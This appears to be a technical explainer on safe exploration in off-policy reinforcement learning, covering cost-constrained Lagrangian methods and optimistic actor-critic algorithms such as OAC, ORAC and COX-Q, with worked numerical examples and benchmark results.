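# Optimism in the face of uncertainty for safe exploration in off-policy reinforcement learning

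## Exploring under a cost limit with reused data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. To improve, it must sometimes try actions whose outcomes it cannot predict. A bad trial in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but one on a physical machine can wreck the machine or injure somebody. Researchers call the problem of finding good behaviour despite this danger *safe exploration*.

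One line of work on safe exploration measures harm as a *cost*, sets a limit on it, and has the agent learn from stored experience. The agent chooses what to try by *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It acts as if an uncertain option were as good as the evidence plausibly allows, so it tries the option and learns how good it is. The two central algorithms, ORAC (2025) and COX-Q (2026), extend Optimistic Actor-Critic (2019), which explores optimistically but has no cost limit.

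### A robot, a room and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks such as getting a robot across a room to a marked spot with dangerous patches of floor on the way. The simplest robot in the suite has one actuator for turning and another for driving forward or back.

The *state* $s$ is the full situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed and the locations of the hazards. An *action* $a$ is a pair of numbers between −1 and +1, one for each actuator. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually with some randomness. After every step, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward* $r$. For a room like this one, *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) used a reward of 1.0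 for reaching the goal, plus 0.01 times any decrease in the distance to it.

The agent tries to maximize the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$Z_r = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignore the small progress bonus. A shortcut that reaches the goal in 50 steps is worth $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. A detour of 80 steps is worth about 0.448, so on reward alone the robot should take the shortcut.

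Now suppose the shortcut runs through a hazard for ten steps. Safety Gym reports cost separately from reward, and by default the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. If the robot is inside the hazard from step 20 to step 29, the shortcut has a discounted cost of about 7.82, while the detour has a cost of 0.

A *value function* gives the expected total for an action before anyone knows how things will turn out. $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on, and $Q_c(s,a)$ is the same thing for cost. Both obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation, which OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* puts in words: the value of a starting point is the reward expected there plus the value of wherever the agent lands next. In symbols, with $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the next action,

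$$Q_r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q_r(s',a')\right]$$

This lets the agent improve its estimate of a long-run quantity from a single step and a guess about the rest, without watching a whole crossing.

### Learning from stored steps

Many common algorithms are *on-policy*, meaning they need fresh data from the current policy for nearly every update and then discard it. *Off-policy* algorithms learn about one policy from data that other policies collected, including earlier versions of that policy. They store past transitions in a *replay buffer*. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state.

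Old transitions stay useful because they record what the environment did, which does not depend on why the robot chose that action. Only the continuation after $s'$ depends on the policy, and the learner fills that in by drawing a new action $a'$ from its current policy. (The buffer does have a blind spot: it covers only the places where earlier policies went, and estimates for anywhere else are extrapolation.)

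Reusing data reduces the number of steps a robot needs to learn, which matters a great deal for physical robots. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes a small four-legged robot that learned to walk from 160,000 steps, about two hours of real time, with no simulation or pretraining. An untrained policy makes the robot fall, and enough falls damage the hardware, so learning in fewer steps also reduces breakages.

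The algorithm behind that result, Soft Actor-Critic, came from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*. It trains two kinds of neural network together. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critics* estimate $Q_r$. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a teaching guide, sets out the loop in roughly these steps:

1. In the current state the actor outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions with mean $\mu_T$ and covariance $\Sigma_T$. The agent draws an action from it, squashes the action into the allowed range and carries it out.
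2. The agent adds the resulting transition to the replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of old transitions and computes a target for each, $y = r + \gamma\left[\min(Q_1, Q_2)(s',a') - w \log \pi(a'|s')\right]$. It then moves both critics toward $y$.
4. It changes the actor so that the actor's actions score higher on $\min(Q_1,Q_2)(s,a) - w\log\pi(a|s)$.

The term with $w$ is a bonus for randomness, or *entropy*, which keeps the actor from settling on one action too early. The critics inside the target are slow-moving averages of the trained ones, which makes learning more stable.

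Taking the minimum in steps 3 and 4 guards against overestimation, because an actor trained to maximize the critics' estimates will favor actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose an action's true value is 6 and the two critics estimate 5 and 8. With only the second critic, the actor would be trained as if the action were worth 8. The minimum tends to be too low, but underestimating reward is usually less harmful than overestimating it. For cost, underestimation is the dangerous error, so the same method can't be used without changes.

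This algorithm explores only through the random draw in step 1. The draws fall on either side of the mean, without favoring higher reward or lower cost. When testing the finished policy, OpenAI's version uses the mean action instead of a random draw.

### The limit on cost

Ray and colleagues give two reasons against subtracting a fixed penalty from the robot's reward to keep it out of the hazards. First, nobody can tell before running the algorithm which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If it is too small, the robot learns to cut through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing at all. Second, even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy takes no account of what happens during training.

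They recommend the *constrained Markov decision process* instead, which keeps reward and cost apart and puts a ceiling $d$ on the cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, the paper that introduced COX-Q, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right] \le d$$

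where the averages run over the states that the policy visits and the actions it takes there. A person still has to write the cost function, and a harm that the function leaves out stays outside the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour to another place. Their reply is that a learner can also infer cost functions from human data, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward does.

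Benchmarks usually state the cost limit $d$ as an undiscounted sum over an episode, while the critics work with discounted sums. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, converts one into the other by assuming that cost arrives evenly over the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 10 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of almost exactly 1. Yang acknowledges that the assumption is not strictly correct, and the resulting error can be large. For example, ten hazard steps can meet the undiscounted limit of 10 but have a discounted cost of 7.82, well over the discounted limit of 1.

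To solve the constrained problem, most off-policy methods turn the limit into a penalty whose size the algorithm learns. This is the *Lagrangian* form:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\left[Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,(Q_c(s,a) - d)\right]$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between two updates. With $\lambda$ fixed, it improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. With the policy fixed, it raises $\lambda$ if the expected cost is above $d$ and lowers it if the cost is below $d$, keeping $\lambda$ at or above zero.

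Suppose the robot is trained this way, with $d = 1$ and only the two routes to choose from. At $\lambda = 0$ cost is not penalized, so the robot takes the shortcut. The two routes are equally good at $\lambda = (0.605 - 0.448)/7.82$, or about 0.020. If each update changes $\lambda$ by 0.001 times the excess cost, three updates on the shortcut raise it to 0.0205, and the robot switches to the detour. The detour's cost is 1 below the limit, so $\lambda$ then falls by 0.001 per update. After one update it is below 0.020 again, and the robot returns to the shortcut through the hazard.

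A neural network shifts its behaviour gradually rather than flipping between two routes, but the cycle still occurs. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to this oscillation and overshoot. The ordinary update reacts only to the accumulated excess of cost. They added one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, which damped the swings. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the starting value of $\lambda$ also matters, because the agent may break the limit while $\lambda$ is still too small and learns slowly if $\lambda$ starts too large.

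In the example, the best policy under this limit mixes the two routes, taking the shortcut in about 13% of crossings and the detour in the rest, for an expected cost of exactly 1. A limit on the average cost permits this however bad an individual shortcut is. A stricter version limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the mean cost over the worst fraction of outcomes.

Adding the Lagrangian to Soft Actor-Critic requires a cost critic, which learns $Q_c$ from the same replay buffer, with target $c + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$ and no entropy bonus. The actor then maximizes $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ plus the entropy bonus. The multiplier $\lambda$ now depends on a learned estimate, so if the critic underestimates cost, $\lambda$ falls when it should rise. Li and colleagues identify this underestimation as a frequent cause of unsafe policies in off-policy learning. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide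 Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports a related problem in existing off-policy methods, where the multiplier often oscillates and the learner keeps sampling policies that are high in both reward and risk.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a bet on one of them

Suppose the robot has never driven through the far left corner of the room, so it cannot predict whether there is a hazard there. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and a few visits would remove it.

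*Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, and no amount of data removes it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ORAC, uses a maze with a short route and a long one. The short route has a lower average cost, but there is a small probability that a guard appears on it and raises the cost far above the limit. Even an agent that knew this probability exactly could not tell whether the guard would be there next time.

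This difference determines what is worth exploring. The agent learns something by visiting the corner, but once it knows the odds on the guarded route, another trip there repeats the risk without adding information.

Optimism is a way of spending trials where they buy information. A University of Washington lecture explains it with a restaurant menu: assume you will love every dish you have not tried, and you will keep ordering new ones until you have good reason to stop. The standard mathematical setting is the *bandit*, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives the rule, which goes back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. For payouts between 0 and 1 and a total of $T$ pulls, compute for each arm

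$$\text{upper confidence bound} = \text{average payout so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{N}}$$

where $N$ is how often the player has pulled that arm, and pull the arm with the highest bound.

Say $T = 1000$. Arm A has given an average reward of 0.60 over 400 pulls, and arm B has given 0.50 over 100. The upper bound for A is $0.60 + 0.186 = 0.786$ and the bound for B is $0.50 + 0.372 = 0.872$, so the optimistic player pulls B. If B's rewards average 0.35 from here on, its overall average falls and its interval narrows. After 33 such pulls its bound is 0.785, just below A's, and the player goes back to A. Had B been the better arm, the same pulls would have revealed it. A player who chose by average alone would have stayed with A and never learned whether B was better.

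Neural-network critics have no such formula for the width of the interval. Researchers therefore write the upper confidence bound as the estimate plus $\beta$ times a measure of the estimate's epistemic uncertainty, and choose $\beta$ by hand. The lower confidence bound subtracts the same term.

### When the optimistic guess is about cost

The player wasted 33 pulls on arm B by being wrong about its reward. Those pulls lost the player a little income, but they corrected the estimate.

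The robot's cost limit is 1. It estimates that the detour costs 0.8, give or take 0.1, but it has hardly any data on a narrow gap between two hazards, where the cost could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.5. If the robot is optimistic about cost, it uses the low end of each range, so the gap appears to be within the limit and to have a lower cost than the detour, and the robot drives in. If the true cost is 3, repeated trips will correct the estimate here too, but each trip causes the harm that the limit was meant to prevent. If the correction takes as many trials as it did for arm B, the robot goes through the gap 33 times.

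A robot that avoids every doubtful option never corrects a cost estimate that is too high, because that correction also requires a visit. If the gap is in fact safe, the robot will keep taking the longer route forever.

In off-policy learning, the cost limit in the Lagrangian applies to the *target policy*, which the algorithm is learning, but a separate *exploration policy* picks the robot's actions during data collection. An optimistic method deliberately makes the exploration policy differ from the target policy, so the exploration policy can exceed the cost limit even when the target policy satisfies $\mathbb{E}[Q_c] \le d$.

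*Training cost* is what the agent incurs while it collects data, and *test cost* is what the finished policy incurs during evaluation. Li and colleagues hold that $d$ should bound both, and they observe that on-policy methods meet this requirement naturally while off-policy methods do not. This somewhat overstates the case for on-policy methods. Their training and test costs are the same quantity, but that quantity can still be large early in training, when $\lambda$ may be too low. In the 2021 experiment with the goal and hazards, the three comparison methods were all on-policy and designed to respect constraints, yet all three made unsafe mistakes while they learned.

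A method that incurs less cost than another during data collection can even incur more in testing. Li and colleagues trained several algorithms to drive a simulated car through an intersection without traffic lights, and counted collisions and departures from the road. CAL, an off-policy method without optimistic exploration, had 739 such events during data collection and 24 in 2,000 test episodes. A variant of ORAC had 3,589 during data collection and 19 in the tests. They trained each method only once, so the small difference in the tests may be due to chance. The nearly fivefold difference during data collection, which tests of the finished policies would not reveal, is harder to attribute to chance.

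Whether the cost limit must hold during training depends on where the agent learns. Yang points out that with a faithful simulator or a closed laboratory, only the deployed policy has to be safe, and crashes during training are tolerable. Without either, the agent has to be safe during both training and deployment. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

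Ray and colleagues therefore want evaluations to cover all of training, not just separate test runs. They measure the *cost rate*, which is total cost divided by total steps. A limit of 10 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a rate of 0.01. They acknowledge that a run that alternates between unsafe and overly cautious behavior can have the same rate as a steady one.

Yang argues that nobody can ensure safety during training for an agent that learns from scratch, because the agent has to take some harmful actions before it has any evidence that they are harmful. Avoiding all of them requires knowledge from another source. The algorithm in the 2021 paper took no unsafe actions in its hazard room, but it worked on a version of the room divided into a 50-by-50 grid and predicted danger from features that already encoded the distance to the hazards. An agent that starts with untrained critics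 and continuous actions has no such help, so a limit on its training cost can realistically mean an average that settles near $d$ as the critics improve, with the worst violations likely to come early.

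## Steering exploration by optimism when there is no cost limit

The slot-machine player could compute an upper confidence bound for every arm and pull the arm with the highest. A robot whose actions are pairs of real numbers cannot do this because it has infinitely many possible actions. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm, OAC, that instead finds the direction in which the upper bound rises and shifts the robot's actions that way, which takes little computation. OAC is Soft Actor-Critic with a different rule for choosing actions during data collection.

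### Two faults in how actor-critics explore

The first fault is *pessimistic underexploration*. Soft Actor-Critic trains its actor on the smaller of two value estimates. Suppose the robot is learning how hard to turn at a doorway. The best action is −0.6, but the lower estimate has a false peak at −0.2. The actor moves to that peak and narrows its distribution around it, because actions on either side score worse. It then rarely samples −0.6, which would expose the mistake. The entropy bonus keeps the distribution from collapsing completely, but the policy is still too narrow where it should explore more widely.

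An estimate that is too high does not set this trap, because it attracts the agent and the new data correct it, as happened with arm B. (The direct evidence that the trap occurs in practice is thin. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the lower estimate and the policy for six random states from training runs on a simulated four-legged "ant", and they point to one of the six.)

The second fault is that a Gaussian policy is *directionally uninformed*, because it samples actions equally often on either side of its mean. The mean reached its current value through many small updates, so earlier policies have already covered one side. If the mean has drifted from 0.5 down to 0.2, for example, the replay buffer already has plenty of data for actions just above 0.2. Only samples below 0.2 are likely to improve the critics much, so roughly half of the exploration is wasted.

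### From two critics to a shifted policy

OAC starts from the two critics that Soft Actor-Critic already has. It takes their mean as the estimate and half the gap between them as the epistemic uncertainty:

$$\mu_Q = \frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2}, \qquad \sigma_Q = \frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2}$$

Two networks trained toward the same targets give a crude measure of uncertainty, but a nearly free one. The upper confidence bound is then

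$$Q_{\text{UB}} = \mu_Q + \beta\,\sigma_Q$$

Suppose the two critics estimate an action's value at 10 and 12, so the mean is 11 and the uncertainty is 1. Subtracting the uncertainty from the mean gives 10, the smaller estimate, so the minimum used in Soft Actor-Critic is a lower confidence bound. With $\beta = 1$, the upper bound is 12, the larger estimate. With $\beta = 4$, it is 15, well above both estimates. If both critics estimate a second action's value at 11.5, that action ranks higher on the lower bound (11.5 to 10), but the first action ranks higher on the upper bound with $\beta = 4$ (15 to 11.5).

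Searching for the action with the highest upper bound at every step would be slow. OAC replaces the bound with a straight-line approximation around the target policy's mean $\mu_T$:

$$\bar{Q}_{\text{UB}}(s,a) = a^\top g + \text{const}, \qquad g = \nabla_a Q_{\text{UB}}(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_T}$$

Each actuator has one entry in the gradient $g$, equal to the rate at which the upper bound rises as that actuator's input increases. Automatic differentiation computes $g$ in about the same time as the gradients the actor already needs.

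A straight line has no highest point, so the problem needs a limit on how far the exploration policy may move. OAC limits the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Write $\pi_T$ for the target policy and $\pi_E$ for an exploration policy with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi_E}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}\left[a^\top g\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{KL}(\pi_E,\,\pi_T) \le \delta$$

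This cap on distance is the *trust region*. Ciosek and colleagues want it partly for stable learning, since it keeps the data close to what the target policy would collect, and partly because the straight line is accurate only near $\mu_T$. They add that it makes catastrophically bad actions less likely. This is the closest OAC comes to safety, but it falls well short because the cap does not limit cost, and a small change in steering can be enough to put the robot in a hazard.

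The solution takes a few lines. The average of a linear function depends only on the mean of the distribution, so a change of covariance would use up some of the allowance $\delta$ and gain nothing. The exploration policy therefore keeps $\Sigma_E = \Sigma_T$. With equal covariances the limit becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-\mu_T)^\top \Sigma_T^{-1}(\mu-\mu_T) \le \delta$$

and the best $\mu$ lies on its boundary. Introducing a multiplier $\nu$ for the limit and setting the derivative to zero gives $g = \nu\,\Sigma_T^{-1}(\mu-\mu_T)$, or $\mu = \mu_T + \Sigma_T g/\nu$. Substituting that into the boundary condition gives $g^\top\Sigma_T g/\nu^2 = 2\delta$, so $\nu = \|g\|_\Sigma/\sqrt{2\delta}$, where $\|g\|_\Sigma$ stands for $\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma_T\, g}$. The result is

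$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma_T\, g}{\|g\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \Sigma_E = \Sigma_T$$

At every step, the agent recomputes this shift, samples an action from the shifted Gaussian, stores the transition, and discards the exploration policy. Each iteration takes as long as an iteration of Soft Actor-Critic. ORAC (McCarthy and colleagues) and COX-Q (Li and colleagues) both build on this shift to explore under a cost limit.

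### The direction and length of the shift

With a single actuator the formula shrinks to almost nothing. Write $\sigma_T$ for the standard deviation of the target policy. Then $\Sigma_T\,g/\|g\|_\Sigma = \sigma_T^2\, g/(\sigma_T |g|)$, which is $+\sigma_T$ or $-\sigma_T$ depending on the sign of $g$, and so

$$\mu_E = \mu_T \pm \sqrt{2\delta}\;\sigma_T$$

The size of the gradient cancels out, so it doesn't affect how far the exploration mean moves. In an example with $\mu_T = 0.2$, $\sigma_T = 0.1$ and $\sqrt{2\delta} = 2$, the critics' mean falls by 3 per unit of action near 0.2 and their half-gap rises by 1. The lower bound has slope $-3 - 1 = -4$, so training pushes the target policy toward smaller actions. The upper bound with $\beta = 4$ has slope $-3 + 4 = +1$, so the exploration mean moves the other way, to 0.4. If the half-gap rose by 10 per unit instead, the upper bound's slope would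 be +37 and the exploration mean would still be 0.4. If it rose by only 0.5, the upper bound's slope would be −1 and the exploration mean would move to 0.0.

Uncertainty can thus reverse the shift, but the shift's length is always $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations of the policy, with $\delta$ set by hand in advance. High uncertainty has no effect if it is the same for all nearby actions, since only its slope enters $g$.

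With several actuators, how the shift is divided between them depends on both the gradient and the covariance. Suppose the robot's policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 for turning and 0.3 for driving, and the gradient of the upper bound is 4 for turning and 1 for driving. With $\sqrt{2\delta} = 2$, the shift is 0.16 in turning and 0.36 in driving. The driving input shifts more despite its smaller gradient because its standard deviation is larger. Doubling both gradients would leave both shifts the same.

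Unlike the slot-machine player's bonus, which shrank as the pulls accumulated, OAC's shift does not shrink as the critics come to agree. Once they agree, it points in the direction that increases their mean estimate, and it gets shorter only if the target policy narrows.

That dependence on the policy's width also limits how well OAC corrects the first fault. If the target policy has narrowed around a false peak, the exploration policy is just as narrow, and its mean shifts proportionally less. In the doorway example the better action is 0.4 away from the peak. With $\sqrt{2\delta} = 2$, a policy with standard deviation 0.1 moves its exploration mean by 0.2, and a policy with standard deviation 0.01 moves it by 0.02. Ciosek and colleagues write in their introduction that the upper bound determines the exploration covariance, but their solution leaves the covariance unchanged. OAC does fix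 the second fault, equal sampling on both sides, at least when $g$ points the right way.

The tuned settings partly make up for this by allowing a large step. Tuning on four tasks gave $\sqrt{2\delta} = 6.86$ and $\beta = 4.66$. For the ant, which has eight actuators, a shift of 6.86 spread evenly is about 2.4 standard deviations per actuator. A straight line probably doesn't approximate the upper bound well at that distance. But performance on the ant was good over a broad range of $\sqrt{2\delta}$, so the method does not seem to need an accurate approximation there.

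### Why the learning stays pessimistic

OAC uses the upper bound only to choose actions. Its critics still learn from the smaller of the two estimates, and its actor still maximizes a lower bound.

Optimistic values are kept out of the training target because the Bellman equation would pass their errors back to earlier actions. Suppose the two critics value an action at 10 and 12, its optimistic value is 15, and its true value is 10. If the target used 15, the targets for actions leading to it would be too high by 4.95 (with $\gamma = 0.99$), and those inflated values would enter the targets of still earlier actions. Using the optimistic value only to choose what to try next avoids this error, because the resulting transition records the actual reward and next state. The upper bound then affects the critics only through which transitions enter the replay buffer.

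The actor in the tuned version is more pessimistic than Soft Actor-Critic's. It maximizes $\mu_Q - 3.65\,\sigma_Q$, which is 7.35 in the example, while Soft Actor-Critic would use 10.

*Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* (Nauman and Cygan, 2025) also uses an optimistic policy for exploration and a pessimistic one for learning. When the optimistic policy was used for both, the average score over 15 tasks fell to 8% of the full method's score with 2 training updates per environment step, and to 17% with 16 updates.

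### The 2019 results

Ciosek and colleagues tested OAC on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where a simulated body earns reward mostly for moving forward. OAC did somewhat better than Soft Actor-Critic on the ant, matched it on a two-legged walker, and reached the best final performance on a one-legged hopper. On HalfCheetah, a running two-legged body, results varied so much between runs that Ciosek and colleagues drew no conclusion.

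The main result was on Humanoid, the most difficult of the five tasks, on which nothing had been tuned. With four training updates per environment step, OAC reached a final score of 5033 ± 147, about 10% higher than Soft Actor-Critic's 4586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). The intervals do not overlap.

This comparison alone doesn't show that optimism caused OAC's lead over Soft Actor-Critic, because the two methods differed in more than exploration. OAC's actor used a more pessimistic lower bound, and in the four-update runs its slow-moving target critics followed the trained critics at a different rate.

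An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of optimism. It kept the shift but computed its direction from the lower bound instead of the upper one, so the agent still leaned toward actions with high estimates but no longer toward uncertain ones. This made performance worse on Humanoid. On the other four tasks, the upper bound gave a slight improvement or none, so most of any gain OAC made there probably came from shifting the policy toward higher estimates rather than toward uncertain actions.

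### Training a separate optimistic actor

OAC's exploration policy is the target policy with its mean shifted, so both have the same variance. Several later designs train a second actor network to explore, which removes the linear approximation and lets the exploration policy have its own variance.

In Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic, the optimistic actor maximizes the upper bound minus a penalty on its KL divergence from the pessimistic actor. OAC fixes $\beta$ by hand, but this method adjusts it during training. If the two actors are closer together than a chosen target, the method raises $\beta$ and relaxes the penalty. If they are too far apart, it lowers $\beta$ and strengthens the penalty. The target applies to the average over states, so the optimistic actor can move far from the pessimistic one in some states and stay close in others, which OAC's fixed length does not allow. The method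 takes about 15% more computing time than Soft Actor-Critic.

Nauman and Cygan compared it with OAC and several other methods on 30 locomotion and manipulation tasks, using the same network sizes and common settings, with ten runs each. It reached the best competitor's final performance in 60% of the environment steps. Removing the KL penalty cut its score to 42% of the full method's with 2 updates per step and 77% with 16. They suspect this is because a learner does badly on data from a policy that behaves too differently from its own.

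In *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue, by contrast, that the trust region keeps the explorer from the actions that would best correct the critics. Their method uses a separate optimistic actor without a trust region and corrects for the mismatch in the data directly.

The actor's update should average over the states that the target policy visits, but in practice it averages over the states in the buffer, and an adventurous explorer fills the buffer with states that the target policy rarely reaches. The remedy is to weight each stored state-action pair by

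$$\frac{d^{\pi_T}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi_T}$ is how often the target policy would encounter the pair and $d^{\mathcal{D}}$ is how often it occurs in the buffer. A pair that makes up 2% of the buffer but 6% of the target policy's experience gets a weight of 3. Nobody knows these frequencies, so the algorithm trains additional networks to estimate the ratio, using a family of techniques called DICE. It applies the weights to both actors and to the critics.

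Li, Cheng and colleagues checked the estimated ratios by using them to predict the target policy's average reward per step from the buffer. The predictions matched the measured reward well on three of five MuJoCo tasks and were close on the other two. The full method beat OAC on four of the tasks and equalled it on HalfCheetah. Without the weights, its performance dropped substantially on three tasks and somewhat on the other two. Adding the weights to ordinary OAC helped a lot on Hopper, a little on Humanoid and Ant, and not at all on the remaining two. This would be expected if the trust region already keeps most of the mismatch small.

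The two ablation results are more compatible than the two positions. Leaving the exploration policy unconstrained hurt performance in both ablations when nothing else compensated for it, and either penalizing distance or correcting the data repaired most of the harm.

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic*, increase optimism gradually during training. They train one pessimistic and one optimistic actor and explore with a blend of the two actors' Gaussian policies. The blend's mean is the weighted average of the two policies' means, and the optimistic actor's weight starts at zero and grows linearly. When it grew too fast, learning became unstable or settled on a poor policy. They suggest that the cautious start might help avoid catastrophic failures early in training, but they did not test that.

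The newest design of this kind is DEVOTE, from Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. One actor maximizes the estimated value, and a second, which picks all the actions during data collection, maximizes that value plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, including ones several steps ahead. Diaz-Bone and colleagues consider ensemble estimates such as the gap between two critics brittle, so they don't base the bonus on them. DEVOTE doesn't cap the distance between the actors or weight the data. The main critic uses the first actor's action to estimate the value of what follows each transition, so that exploratory actions don't distort the value estimates. On two tasks where following the obvious reward leads to a dead end, such as one where an ant's direct path to the goal runs into a wall, DEVOTE had the highest return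 of five methods, which did not include OAC.

### Changing the degree of optimism

All of these methods assume that some optimism helps on every task. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same algorithm. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah, and the pessimistic version did better on Hopper.

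The TOP algorithm therefore treats the choice of $\beta$ as a bandit problem. At the start of each episode it picks one of two values, −1 or 0. At the end it compares the episode's reward with the previous episode's, and makes the chosen value more likely if the reward went up. Unlike OAC, TOP uses the chosen $\beta$ to train the critics and the actor, and explores by adding random noise to the actor's action. Its optimism is also much milder. For single estimates of 10 and 12, $\beta = 0$ gives the average, 11, and $\beta = -1$ gives about 9.6 (TOP's measure of the gap is larger than OAC's by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$). The finding that critics can tolerate some optimism is therefore consistent with the case against training them on 15.

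TOP matched the better of the two fixed versions on both tasks. Its degree of optimism also changed within a run, which is impossible with a constant $\beta$. On the ant task, it became more pessimistic in the first half of training and more optimistic in the second.

*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes the bandit for being slow. The bandit gets one signal per episode, so it can only choose among very few candidate values, and an immediate rise in reward is a poor guide to how well the agent is learning overall. On the walker and ant tasks, moderate pessimism worked well, but the bandit did not find it. The paper instead proposes estimating the critics' bias after every training update, which did better than TOP's procedure when both were tested in the same algorithm.

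### Later tests of the shift

Two of these papers repeated the comparison of OAC with Soft Actor-Critic on tasks from the 2019 study. The 2021 columns below come from Moskovitz and colleagues, who averaged ten runs of a million steps, and the 2025 columns come from Shahrooei and Baheri, who averaged five runs. The two papers used different versions of the tasks, so scores are comparable only between columns from the same year.

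| Task | Soft Actor-Critic, 2021 | OAC, 2021 | Soft Actor-Critic, 2025 | OAC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3421 | 4761 | 5307 | 5867 |
| HalfCheetah | 10815 | 11723 | 5410 | 5211 |
| Hopper | 2237 | 2896 | not tested | not tested |
| Walker2d | 4984 | 4786 | 3939 | 4113 |
| Humanoid | 5315 | 5349 | 5087 | 4850 |

OAC's lead on Humanoid, the main result of the original paper, was under 1% in 2021, and by 2025 OAC was behind. The original lead came from runs with four training updates per step, which may explain part of the difference, although OAC was also ahead in 2019 with one update per step.

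The ant is the only task where OAC came out ahead in both later tests, by 39% in 2021 and 11% in 2025. The 2025 result is not decisive, since the standard deviation across runs was 292 for OAC and 418 for Soft Actor-Critic. On HalfCheetah in 2025, the standard deviation exceeded 2,000 for both algorithms, so that row is very weak evidence of which is better.

Shahrooei and Baheri also ran both algorithms on the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated bodies. OAC did better on most of those tasks, sometimes clearly. It scored 671 against 578 on Walker Run and 99 against 23 on Humanoid Run, though neither algorithm came close to solving Humanoid Run. OAC did worse on Hopper Hop, scoring 63 against 116. Variation between runs was large there too, but the direction agrees with what Moskovitz and colleagues saw on their hopper, where the more optimistic learner did worse.

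## Setting the cost limit and the level of risk aversion

Before an agent can explore under a cost limit, someone has to choose the limit and decide whether it applies to the average episode or, for example, to the worst quarter of episodes. The arithmetic behind both choices is short, but mistakes in it are easy to miss because training still runs normally.

### From an episode limit to a critic limit

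Converting an episode limit into a discounted one relies on the assumption that cost arrives evenly. Each of the episode's $T$ steps then costs $d_{\text{episode}}/T$, and the discounted sum from the first step is

$$d = \frac{d_{\text{episode}}}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t = d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost limit of 10 over 400 steps becomes a discounted limit of $d = 10 \times 0.982/4 \approx 2.46$, since $\gamma^{400}$ is about 0.018. With $\gamma = 0.975$, $\gamma^{400}$ is almost zero and $d$ is about 1.0. McCarthy and colleagues chose 0.99 for ORAC's navigation tasks, and Li and colleagues chose 0.975 for COX-Q, with the same episode length and limit.

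Suppose someone skips the conversion and sets $d = 10$. With $\gamma = 0.975$, a robot that spends a quarter of its steps in hazards has a discounted cost of about $0.25/0.025 = 10$. This does not exceed the limit, so $\lambda$ does not rise, and the robot incurs a cost of 100 per episode, ten times what was intended. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same mistake allows a cost of about 41 per episode. The critic's estimate would stay at the limit, so the error would be visible only in the episode totals.

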